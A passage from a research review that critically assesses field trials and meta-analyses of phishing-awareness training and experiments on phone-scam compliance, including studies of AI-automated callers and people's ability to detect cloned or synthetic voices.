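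*Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher experiment by Kim and colleagues (2020) at a manufacturing company, where employees who fell for a test email were randomly assigned to be punished or not. The security team visited the punished employees, who also temporarily lost access to the internal network, had to explain themselves in writing and learned that their annual review might suffer. They were 25 percentage points less likely than unpunished employees to fall for a second email, but still about twice as likely as people who had avoided the first. Punishment can evidently change behaviour, but few employers would accept treating staff this way.

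The Swiss trial was too small to settle some of its other questions. The significant result for the immediate training page depends heavily on the people who fell for all three emails (ten in the control group and one in the training group). Lain and colleagues also report that mandatory training did not help the most susceptible employees. But in the group that received only warnings, 21 people failed at least twice and so faced mandatory training, and two of them failed all three tests. In the control group, 40 people failed at least twice, and ten of them failed all three. The difference is not significant, but if anything it favours mandatory training.

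The company also promised some groups a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. The offer did not significantly change how many emails people reported or how often they fell for phishing. Most interviewees said the chocolates would not influence them, and some objected to being rewarded for doing their job.

### Training before the test

Rozema and Davis studied mandatory training that employees at a financial technology company completed before any test email arrived. The company randomly assigned staff to lecture videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or a control group that would train later. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

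| Group | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between trained and untrained staff was significant. With only 462 people in the control group, the study could not have detected a benefit as small as the hospital's, so it does not establish the claim in the paper's title that training "(still) does not work". The results are consistent with anything from a reduction in the click rate of about two percentage points to an increase of about three and a half. The company kept the control group small because most employees had to complete annual training for regulatory reasons. The comparison between the two courses is much more precise, and suggests that the exercises lowered the click rate by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

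The number of people analysed is also not entirely clear. The company assigned 14,051 employees to the three groups. Rozema and Davis analysed the 12,511 who completed the study, but their main statistical tests appear to include only about 12,095. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing trials publish a diagram of how many people they assigned, treated, followed up and analysed, to show such losses. The losses probably did not distort the comparison much, because about 89% of each trained group and 87% of the control group remained.

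In Rozema and Davis's trial, training appeared to increase clicks on easy emails and reduce them on hard ones, although they had expected it to help most with easy emails. Its estimated effect was nine to ten points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. They call this interaction non-significant, but its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The finding would be important if it were confirmed, since attackers prefer emails that are hard to recognise. But nobody had predicted it, and it depends on a control group in which only about 170 people received a hard email, so another trial needs to test it.

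### Feedback at a health company and a message at a Norwegian hospital

Bender and colleagues tested brief feedback on about 11,000 employees of a health company in Florida. The company randomly assigned them to receive feedback or not, then sent everyone two simulated phishing emails two weeks apart. In the feedback group, people who fell for the first email immediately saw a page with tips. People who neither fell for it nor reported it received an email a week later congratulating them and stressing the importance of reporting.

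Among those who had fallen for the first email, 40% of the feedback group fell for the second, compared with 50% of those without feedback. Among those who had ignored the first email, the rates were 20% and 22%. Both differences were significant.

The smaller effect probably did more good because it applied to far more people. About 9% of employees fell for the first email, so a ten-point drop among them lowers the rate for the whole workforce by about 0.9 points. About 80% ignored it, so a two-point drop among them lowers the overall rate by about 1.6 points. Embedded training never reaches this second group. Sending them a short email may therefore prevent more clicks than a teaching page does, at least over the week between the email and the test in this study.

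Reminders do not always work, even over a much shorter time. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment by Junger and colleagues (2017) with 290 visitors to a Dutch shopping district. Some received a leaflet warning about phishing, some answered questions about it, and some did neither. Researchers then asked them for their email address and nine digits of their bank account number. Across all groups, 79.1% gave an email address and 43.5% gave the nine digits. Neither the leaflet nor the questions made a difference. People may not have connected a warning about phishing with a person asking questions in the street.

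*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a message instead of training at a hospital in Norway. The researchers randomly assigned about 830 staff to one of two versions of a questionnaire, one of which included a message meant to make people uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. All staff with a working email address then received a simulated phishing email.

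Of the respondents who had seen the message, 44% (14 of 32) clicked, compared with 65% (22 of 34) of those who had answered the other version. The 95% confidence interval for this 21-point gap ran from a 45-point reduction in clicking to a 3-point increase. Among the 753 people who did not answer, 53% clicked. The planned test across all three groups found no significant difference.

The hospital randomised which questionnaire people received, but fewer than one in ten were in the final comparison, and the message could have affected who finished the questionnaire. Comparing everyone sent one version with everyone sent the other would have avoided this problem, but Yeng and colleagues combined all the non-respondents into a single group. Even if the message changed the click rate among respondents by 21 percentage points, it would have changed the rate among everyone sent that version by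 less than two points.

### Effects on clickers and effects on the workforce

Much of the apparent disagreement between the training trials comes from whom they compared.

| Trial | People compared | Measure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All staff | Clicks per email | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | All staff | Dangerous actions per email | 3.7% | 4.6% |
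| Rozema and Davis | All staff | Clicks on one email | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Bender and colleagues | People who fell for an earlier email | Fell for the next | 50% | 40% |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | People who had submitted a password | Did so again | 31.5% | 21.9% |

Both trials that followed only people who had already made a mistake found a benefit of about ten points. The three trials that counted everyone found differences of less than two points in either direction. These results are compatible if the training page has a moderate effect on the minority who see it, though the 15-month study is an exception.

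Timing may explain that exception. In the two trials with large benefits, the next email came within weeks. The hospital sent one a month, and the 15-month study sent one roughly every two months. Lain and colleagues suggest that a reminder makes people alert only for a while, so studies with long gaps may miss the benefit. This would explain why training showed no benefit in the 15-month study, but not why people who received it did worse. The trials also differed in their lures, pages and workforces. An employer could test the idea by randomly varying how long people wait for the next email.

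If fading is the explanation, the large benefits say little about protection against a real attack, which may come months after the last test.

### The case for training

Training might work better if more people read it, but the evidence suggests the gain would be limited. Even if the interactive exercise in San Diego caused all of the apparent benefit among people who finished it, it would lower a 12% risk by only about two percentage points. At the financial company, staff completed the training and took a quiz, but trained employees still clicked about as often as the small control group.

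Weak content is a more plausible explanation for training's poor results. Most courses teach people to look for warning signs, which many of the Swiss employees who failed tests already knew. Hydari and colleagues summarise an experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2017) with 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about what a message wants them to do, reduced susceptibility more than either training in rules or no training. Adding pictures to the text made no difference. The advantage of mindfulness training fits the view that people fail more through inattention than ignorance, but the experiment was small and took place at one university. Ho and colleagues accept that very different methods, such as live instruction tailored to a person's mistakes, might also do better, if employers could afford them.

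Training might also lead people to report more phishing even if they click just as often. The San Diego trial did not measure reporting. At the financial company, trained staff reported slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The best evidence comes from the Florida health company. Among people there who had ignored the first email, 10% of those given feedback reported the second, compared with 7% of those given none. That is a worthwhile gain, but it followed an email that specifically asked people to report. Among people who had fallen for the first email, the increase in reporting from 15% to 19% was not statistically significant.

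The most serious objection to these trials is that their control groups were already exposed to their employers' anti-phishing programmes. The San Diego control group had taken the same annual course as everyone else and knew that the hospital ran phishing tests. Seeing an error page after clicking may also have made some of them suspicious. Employees in both of the Swiss researchers' trials and at the financial company also knew that their employers sent test emails. Trained colleagues may have warned untrained ones. The trials therefore measured the effect of adding a page or a course to an existing programme, and the whole programme could have a larger effect.

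KnowBe4 reports that its customers' phishing susceptibility falls by 40% within 90 days of starting training. Some of that drop could be a real benefit from starting a programme, which these trials could not detect. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign whole workplaces to have a programme or not, then send everyone the same email. That would be difficult because US health privacy rules require security training, and payment card standards also call for it.

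## Meta-analyses of security training compared with the field trials

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually report much larger benefits from training than the big workplace trials found. Most express the benefit as a standardised effect, *d* or the similar *g*. This is the difference between the trained and untrained averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A *d* of 0.75 means the average trained person does better than about 77% of untrained people.

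*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of all kinds of security training. According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, 48 of these studies measured things that are supposed to precede behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions, and 33 measured behaviour, either objectively (by click rates, for example) or by asking people what they did. Some studies measured both.

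Bullee and Junger's *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (2020) looked more narrowly at experiments that tried to make people harder to deceive. Two University of Twente theses covered newer studies. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* reviewed research from 2015 to 2021, and Seinstra's *Information security awareness training to combat social engineering attacks* (2023) reviewed research from 2018 to 2023. Baki and Verma also pooled controlled studies of how well training helps people detect phishing.

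| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prümmer and colleagues | 69 studies | Everything | 0.75 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.92) |
| Prümmer and colleagues | Subgroup | Knowledge, attitudes and the like | 1.02 (0.58 to 1.46) |
| Prümmer and colleagues | Subgroup | Behaviour | 0.36 (−0.09 to 0.80) |
| Baki and Verma | 10 studies | Detecting phishing | 0.68 for emails, 1.68 for websites |
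| *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* | Studies from 2015 to 2021 | Falling victim | 0.50 |
| Seinstra | 22 effect sizes | Vulnerability to social engineering | 0.16 (not significant, p = 0.141) |
| Bullee and Junger | 19 studies, 37 effect sizes, 23,146 people | Vulnerability to social engineering | From none to large |

Results vary so much between studies that none of these averages describes a typical course. Bullee and Junger found that some interventions worked very well and others not at all, and that intensive training and narrowly focused training worked better. The two theses cover overlapping years, yet one average is three times the other.

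Baki and Verma found no significant sign (p = 0.418) of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. But after dropping two outliers they had only ten studies, the minimum they consider worth testing. Selective reporting is also a concern, because 45 of the 82 papers in their review did not give enough data to calculate an effect.

### From an effect size to a click rate

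Prümmer and colleagues' figure for behaviour, 0.36, is the fairest one to compare with the trials. Converting it to a click rate requires some assumptions. One is that each person has an underlying tendency to click, which varies across the workforce in a roughly bell-shaped (logistic) way, and that a click happens when this tendency passes some threshold. Another is that training shifts everyone by the same amount. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is then −*d* × π/√3. For a workforce with the 13.8% click rate of the untrained staff at UC San Diego Health:

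- The logarithm is −0.36 × 1.81 = −0.65, which gives an odds ratio of 0.52.
- A click rate of 13.8% means odds of 0.160.
- Training lowers the odds to 0.160 × 0.52 = 0.083, a click rate of 7.7%.

That is a fall of about six percentage points, compared with one or two in the hospital's own trial. The odds ratio of 0.905 that Ho and colleagues reported converts to a *d* of about 0.055, less than a sixth of the pooled figure.

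However, this gap is uncertain. The interval around 0.36 corresponds to click rates from 3.6% to 15.9%, and the hospital's result is well within that range. Because the average effect could be as high as 0.80, Prümmer and colleagues also go too far when they read their result as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour. Their data do suggest that training changes knowledge more than behaviour, but a rough calculation from the two intervals shows that this difference is only just significant.

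### Possible reasons for the gap

Mixing knowledge with behaviour inflates the headline figure of 0.75, but it cannot explain why the figure for behaviour alone is still well above the hospital's. Self-reports may account for some of that difference, because people who have just taken a security course know the right answers.

In many of the pooled studies, participants also spent much longer on the training than the hospital staff, who typically left the training page within seconds. Baki and Verma list a 15-minute lesson from an instructor and a 40-minute interactive presentation. This difference fits Bullee and Junger's finding about intensity, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the full course at the financial technology company showed no clear benefit.

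Short follow-up probably contributes to the gap as well. Hydari and colleagues note that the mindfulness experiment by Jensen and colleagues, one of the more encouraging studies, tested people ten days after training. The two workplace trials that retested people within weeks, and only those who had already been fooled, also come closer to the pooled 0.36. The same conversion gives a *d* of about 0.22 for the feedback at the Florida health company and 0.27 for the immediate training page in the six-week trial by Lain and colleagues. Much of the gap may therefore come from which people a study counts and how soon it tests them.

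Small samples can exaggerate effects, since a small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. For example, an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), found that interactive training raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group. It used data from about 4,000 people, apparently from the fintech trial. In that trial's full analysis of 12,511 people, the increase was about 11% and no longer significant.

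Participants in the field trials may also have known more before training than those in the studies covered by the meta-analyses. In two of the studies that Baki and Verma reviewed, training helped novices and people of intermediate skill but not experts. Office workers who take a security course every year are hardly experts, but they have probably already learned most of what a simple course can teach.

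Trials with a proper control group can still show a benefit of more than a point or two. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* tested information about phishing and the experience of a simulated attack in a field experiment. About a third of the control group clicked on the link, and the rate was 7 to 9 percentage points lower in the groups that received an intervention (*d* of about 0.2). Of those in the control group who visited the fake site, 68% went on to enter their password. Information alone lowered this rate by only four points, which was not significant.

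### Two studies without an untrained group

Before-and-after studies report some of the largest declines in click rates. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, studied an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. The institution sent staff simulated phishing emails in July 2021, October 2021 and January 2022. The click rate fell from 25% to 13% to 7%, while the reporting rate rose from 8% to 13% to 18%.

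After July, the experiment had no untrained group. Three branches with 76 people received training material 2, 7 or 14 days before the October email, and everyone else had received it at least 60 days before. In January, the specially treated groups had 218 people, some of whom received a worked example of a phishing email instead of general advice. The October and January rounds could therefore compare only different timings and versions of the material, and neither made much difference.

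The emails also changed. In July, about 68% of staff received an email that used their name and matched their interests, such as a choice of holiday gifts, compared with about 36% in January. These personalised emails drew more clicks in both months. With July's mix, January's click rate would have been about 9.5%, so the change in mix accounts for only two of the 18 points by which the rate fell. No story was used twice, however. July's general email was about COVID-19, while January's offered cheap ice cream and finance lectures. Weaker lures in January could explain much of the fall, since the number of clicks varies so much between lures elsewhere.

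*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 52% reduction in susceptibility over six to eight months. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European holding group through 2024. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or entered data had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of these actions was 8.5% in January and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

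This study had no untrained group either. Tóth and colleagues compared the final rate with KnowBe4's average of 4.1% for organisations with training programmes. That benchmark does not show what would have happened without training, and it comes from different emails and workforces. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports that KnowBe4's customers start with a rate of about a third, roughly four times the holding group's January rate. The close match at the end of the year is therefore not very informative.

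The baseline is also fragile because it comes from one month. Across the year, the success rates of 31 lures ranged from 0% to 36%. Two lures each went to more than three-quarters of the 30 groups of employees. A request to update personal details had a success rate of 10.8%, and a notice about a shared file had a rate of 1.8%. A few more personal-details requests in January and a few more shared-file notices in autumn could have produced much of the decline. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

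Tóth and colleagues also write that people who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But 70% is roughly the share of those people who did not fail again, not a reduction in their risk of failing. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of all emails led to an unsafe action. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten tests, and the course had no effect, about 78% of those who failed at least once would never fail a second time.

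One finding hints at a real benefit from test emails. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, which means they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. They had all passed an introductory course but had received few or no test emails. The tests may have made the others more careful, or the new employees may just not have known yet what the company's genuine emails looked like.

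### How quickly training fades

The evidence on how long the effects of training last is thin and contradictory. Baki and Verma compare four studies that tested people at different intervals after training. Lastdrager and colleagues (2017) found that schoolchildren aged 8 to 13 improved after training, but that the improvement had disappeared after four weeks. University students in another study were more likely to fall for phishing in the second week than in the first. Kumaraguru and colleagues (2010) found no difference between an immediate test and one a week later. The fourth study found no benefit after 10 days but a benefit after 63.

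Differences between the test emails, or chance, seem more likely to explain this result than a lesson that starts working only after two months. Either could equally have produced the apparent decay in the other studies.

Reviews suggest that the effects of training fade, but they don't reliably quantify the decline. In a scoping review of phishing training, Marshall, Sturman and Auton conclude that the short-term effects are well documented but evidence of lasting change is limited. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, which draws on social engineering experiments, states more firmly that awareness training works only for a short time and that merely repeating the same message is also ineffective. Hillman and colleagues compared training given at different times before a test, but the groups trained shortly before it were too small for the comparison to add much.

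A benefit that lasts weeks rather than months would fit most of these results.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

People can avoid phishing by learning to tell fake messages from genuine ones, which psychologists call discrimination, or by distrusting everything a little more. Better discrimination helps people identify more fake emails (hits) without mistaking more genuine emails for fakes (false alarms), whereas general suspicion increases both.

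*It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes a laboratory task in which people correctly judged about three in four emails, both phishing and genuine. The table starts from that result and shows two ways training could raise the number of hits, for 100 phishing and 100 genuine emails.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Better discrimination | 85 | 15 | 85% |
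| More suspicion only | 85 | 38 | 73.5% |

The last row assumes that how suspicious emails seem follows a normal distribution, and that people simply reject more of them. Both kinds of training would score equally well on a phishing test, because it measures only how people respond to fake emails.

The difference matters because most email at work is genuine. If someone receives 1,000 genuine emails and ten fakes, then at the rates in the table, extra suspicion would help them catch one more fake but also make them wrongly distrust about 130 more genuine emails. False alarms are surely rarer in an ordinary inbox than in a task where people know they are looking for fakes, but the trade-off is the same.

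The click rates in the large training trials cannot show whether people became better at recognising phishing or more suspicious of all messages. A trial needs separate scores for phishing and genuine messages to detect a rise in general suspicion. The meta-analyses do not settle the question either. Some of the studies in Baki and Verma's review scored the two kinds of message separately, while others combined them. *Many phish in the 𝒞* describes a randomised experiment that scored them separately, using fakes such as a library renewal reminder alongside a genuine e-card and Facebook notification.

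There is some indirect evidence that suspicion plays a large part. *SoK* describes an experiment by Canfield and colleagues in which people who expected worse consequences judged more emails to be phishing, which meant fewer successful attacks but more false alarms. The warning email's success in the six-week Swiss trial also supports this, because a threat can make people more cautious or persuade them to use skills they already have, but cannot teach them new ones.

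Checking a doubtful message with its supposed sender would help people tell phishing emails from genuine ones, but participants in the laboratory task chose to seek more information for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. Employers could count how many genuine emails staff report as phishing to find out whether their training improves this ability or makes staff more suspicious of all emails. At the Israeli institution, for example, reports of simulated attacks more than doubled, which would be a much better result if reports of genuine emails had stayed level.

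## Compliance with phone calls from human and synthetic voices

Someone who doubts an email can check who sent it before responding, but a phone caller expects an answer within seconds and can hear hesitation and respond to it. The target has no text to reread and no link to inspect, so most of the warning signs that phishing courses teach are missing. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, note that tone of voice also conveys information, and that a caller can change the target's mood early to prepare for a later request.

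The phone also has drawbacks for an attacker, because many people don't pick up and a human caller can deceive only one person at a time. Researchers face the same limits, so experiments on vishing (deception by phone call) tend either to use recordings or to reach only a few dozen or a few hundred people.

### Recorded calls to 3,000 university phones

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) tested ten recorded scam messages on Arizona State University staff who did not know about the study. In March 2017, an automatic dialler called 3,000 work phones, with 300 randomly assigned to each message. The caller claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, in seven messages and from an invented university payroll office in the other three. Listeners who pressed 1 to continue heard a second message asking for the last four digits of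 their Social Security number. The system logged whether they then pressed any digit, but not which one. Another recording then explained the study and asked whether the call had convinced them.

| Lure | Caller ID and voice | Pressed 1 | Entered digits | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS lawsuit | Washington number, synthetic male voice | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| IRS lawsuit | Toll-free number | 6.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
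| IRS lawsuit | Local number | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS lawsuit | Synthetic female voice | 7.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| IRS lawsuit | Human voice, American accent | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS lawsuit | Human voice, Indian accent | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| IRS refund | As in the first row | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| University pay withheld | Local number | 17.7% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| University pay withheld | Local number with an office name | 20.0% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
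| University bonus | Local number | 15.0% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| All ten | – | 8.5% | 4.9% | 3.7% |

The last column leaves out people who entered digits but then said the call had not convinced them. Only about half of those who entered digits said whether it had, so the correction is incomplete. All rates are shares of phones dialled, and most calls reached voicemail, so compliance among people who heard the message must have been higher.

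The more believable lure, the university message, had a visible advantage only at the first step. About 18% of the university calls led someone to press 1, compared with 5% of the IRS calls. Among people who pressed 1, 55% of those who heard a university message went on to enter digits, compared with 62% of those who heard an IRS message.

Tu and colleagues tested seven attributes, using the "possibly tricked" rate and correcting for the number of tests.

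| Attribute | Comparison | Possibly tricked | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed caller and lure | IRS or university | 0.5% or 6.5% | Yes |
| Area code | Washington or toll-free | 0.7% or 4.0% | Yes |
| Gender of voice | Male or female | 0.7% or 3.3% | No |
| Caller name | Not shown or shown | 7.0% or 10.3% | No |
| Type of voice | Synthetic or human | 0.7% or 2.0% | No |
| Accent | Indian or American | 1.0% or 2.0% | No |
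| Motive | Reward or fear | 3.2% or 3.8% | No |

The lure appears to have had an effect beyond that of the caller's area code. In this test, the university calls came from a local number and the IRS calls from a Washington one, but one IRS message that also came from a local number tricked 2.0% of recipients, compared with 7.0% for the withheld-pay message. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Publicity about IRS scams may account for part of the difference, since most people who gave a reason for disbelieving the IRS calls said the agency would never call like that.

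The area code result is weaker. The researchers compared the toll-free and Washington numbers because those two differed most, which makes a chance finding more likely. If everyone who entered digits is counted, the rates are 5.0% and 2.0%, and the difference would not be statistically significant after the correction. The same Washington call, which tricked only two of 300 people, was also used in the comparisons of lure, voice gender and voice type. If its rate was low by chance, all the alternatives look more effective than they are.

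Showing an office name on the caller ID made no significant difference, although the paper's abstract names spoofed caller ID as the key factor. A human voice did not clearly trick more people than the synthetic voices of 2017. But so few people in each group were tricked that the study could easily have missed a doubling of the rate.

The journalism school spotted the calls within three hours and later warned its staff by email. Complaints led the university's ethics board to pause the study for about 12 hours. Calls that varied from person to person would presumably take longer to recognise as one campaign.

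### Live callers and the information they ask for

That study used a recording, which cannot answer questions, so it tested a lure delivered by phone more than it tested a conversation. Harris and colleagues had live callers phone 186 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students had volunteered, knowing that a scam call would come within the next three months, and 58 of them (31%) still handed over what the caller asked for.

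That figure depends heavily on the request. Of the students asked for an email address, 75% gave it, as did 52% of those asked for a postal address. These two requests produced 50 of the 58 disclosures. Of the 109 students asked for something more sensitive, eight (7%) complied. Only one of 58 gave a Social Security number.

Compliance was 44% when callers claimed to be from the registrar's office, 35% for campus IT and 6% for the parking service. Harris and colleagues attribute the low parking figure to poor targeting, since only 62% of the students who received that call owned or could use a car. But the parking callers also never asked for an email or postal address. The only item requested in all three versions was the Social Security number, which almost nobody gave, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the claimed office from the effect of the information requested. The adjusted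 odds ratios of 3 and 4 in favour of the other two offices therefore deserve little weight.

The callers also had to keep to a script. If a student's questions forced them to depart from it significantly, the call counted as a failure. This made the calls comparable, but it removed much of a live caller's advantage, which is being able to try a different approach. One student gave his computer's IP address after asking why the caller needed it.

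### Older adults and a fictitious government agency

The fullest data on the traits of people who comply by phone come from *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023), which tested 644 people in Chicago with an average age of 86. All were already in a long-running study of ageing that had measured their cognition, finances and wellbeing. In late 2021 the participants received letters and up to two calls from an agent of an invented government body, who said there was suspicious activity on their benefits record.

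The agent spoke to 203 of them, including 17 who rang the number in the letter or email. Of the 203, 97 raised doubts and gave no information. Yu and colleagues classed the other 106 as converted, which is 16% of everyone contacted and 52% of those reached. This broad category includes people who merely showed no scepticism. Nearly three-quarters of the converted group gave personal information, and about 5% of all 644 participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

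People who converted scored lower than the sceptics on scam awareness and financial literacy. The difference in awareness was about 0.4 standard deviations, so choosing the less aware person from a pair of one convert and one sceptic would correctly identify the convert about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dementia was more common among converts (14%) than among sceptics (4%), and when the researchers excluded people with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained significant.

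Age, sex, education, trust and loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups. Because most participants were over 75, the lack of an age effect does not show whether people of that age are easier to deceive than people of 40.

### A warning one or two weeks before the call

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested whether a warning protects people and for how long. Four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder one or two weeks earlier.

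| Warning | Complied |
|---|---|
| None remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The result suggests that the warning works for a week and then stops, but this rests on a difference of five people between the two warned groups. An exact test, which suits small groups better than the test in the paper, gives p-values of about 0.06 both for one week compared with two weeks and for one week compared with no warning.

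Bullée and colleagues also sorted people by whether they remembered the material. About two-thirds of potential participants were supposed to receive it, yet more than half of those called ended up in the unwarned group, which therefore probably includes people who got the leaflet and forgot it. People who remember a leaflet may be more attentive to begin with, which would make the warning look more effective after one week but cannot explain the poor result after two weeks.

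The Irvine study is consistent with a rapid decline in the warning's effect. Students complied about as often one to two months after learning that a scam call would come (30%) as two to three months after (32%), so the warning may have worn off within the first month. Because every student had been warned, the study cannot rule out that the warning never helped.

### AI callers in a role-play

For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, an early study in this area, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, an automated caller that combined a late-2023 language model with a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people online to play secretaries at a fictional company and gave them made-up information to look after. Each person took three calls from ViKing, and in one of them it tried to get something confidential, such as a password.

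In all, 124 people (52%) disclosed the information. The disclosure rate was 77% among those told only to act professionally, 58% among those told that secretaries should not disclose confidential information, and 38% among those who also saw examples of such information. A final group was told that phone scammers had already deceived the company and that staff were responsible for protecting its information, and a third of them still disclosed it.

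The researchers tested the four sets of instructions one after another instead of assigning people at random, but a decline this steep is unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute rates are less reliable because participants had nothing of their own to lose, and those with the vaguest instructions could reasonably have thought that their task was to be helpful. The experiment had no human callers, so it does not show whether an AI caller does better or worse than a person.

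After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had suspected it at once or after a few exchanges. If they remembered correctly, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something suspected early on that the caller was a machine, though hindsight probably inflates that number. Automated callers can be legitimate, so people can't tell whether to refuse just by recognising one.

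### AI and human recordings in a survey of 4,100 people

A 2026 survey experiment compared newer AI voices with human ones. It randomly assigned 4,100 US adults to hear a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, then asked them to rate the caller and say whether they would comply. Of those given an AI scam call, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. Some AI voices did about as well as the human recordings.

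The lure again made a large difference. In the most successful scenario, a cloned voice played a sister in distress, and 36% of listeners said they would or might comply. The odds of that response were 5.3 times those for a routine call about a payment card, which implies a rate of about 10% for the routine call. The whole gap can't be attributed to the cloned voice, because the lure and the supposed relationship also differed. When an ordinary human voice asked for a donation, 33% said they would or might comply.

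These answers record what people said they would do, not what they did on a live call. "Would or might" includes people who were unsure, and participants risked nothing by saying yes. People also listen differently when they know researchers want their opinion of a call than when they pick up the phone while cooking.

It is unclear whether this makes the rates too high or too low. A real attacker could press a hesitant target and might clone the voice of someone the target loves, whereas none of the 4,100 people heard their own sister. But the target of a real call could also ask a question only the sister could answer, or phone her. Differences between the recordings are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves, although these differences too might change if the target could talk back.

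### Live calls by AI

Commercial tests reach real employees at work, but the published reports usually leave out details researchers need. Keepnet, which sells vishing simulations, published its own data in the *2024 Voice Phishing (Vishing) Response Report* (2024). In its AI-based test calls during 2023 and early 2024, 6.5% of 3,279 employees at 82 companies shared sensitive information. The rate was 11.5% in customer support and 7.1% in IT, but Keepnet does not say how many people were in either group. If it had called 100 people in customer support, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 19%.

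*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers in live, legitimate debt-collection calls. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers than with human callers, and the share who repaid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average.

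Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. They also describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human staff did, but sold 80% fewer if they began by saying they were AI. A scammer would not volunteer that, so the result for undisclosed AI callers may be more relevant to fraud. Both experiments used systems much older than today's. The AI in Choi and colleagues' experiment improved most in 2021, before the language models that now hold fluent conversations.

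### Recognising a synthetic or cloned voice

If people resist a caller they know to be a machine, their ability to recognise one matters. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested this with recordings in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Participants thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person in about 80% of cases, and they recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60%. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes research in which clones sounded as realistic as recordings of people.

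Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, where people classified real and synthetic voices significantly better than chance. But accuracy of 60% could also be significantly better than chance, and it would be little help during a call.

Synthetic voices may be even harder to detect in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, who correctly identified the voice as human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the synthetic voices also had. The study is very small, with only two synthetic and two human speakers, and its figures are inconsistent. It reports that listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart, but that should produce about 50%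 accuracy, not 37.5%.

In the survey of 4,100 people, listeners correctly identified about 70% of AI voices, but they also mistook more than half of the human callers for AI. Their success with AI voices therefore mostly reflected suspicion of all callers. People who used AI often were no better at telling the voices apart than people who never used it. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded.

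It is harder to say whether people would recognise a bad copy of a voice they know well. Noufi and Ravi (2026), in *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, piloted weekly AI calls in a familiar person's cloned voice, and participants reported friction with the voice's identity. This hints that relatives may notice flaws a stranger would miss. But the pilot did not involve deception, and a listener panicking over a supposed accident may be less critical.

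### Predictors from email that researchers have tested by phone

The influence of the lure carries over best from email to the phone. Evidence on the person is much thinner.

| Predictor | Evidence from phone experiments |
|---|---|
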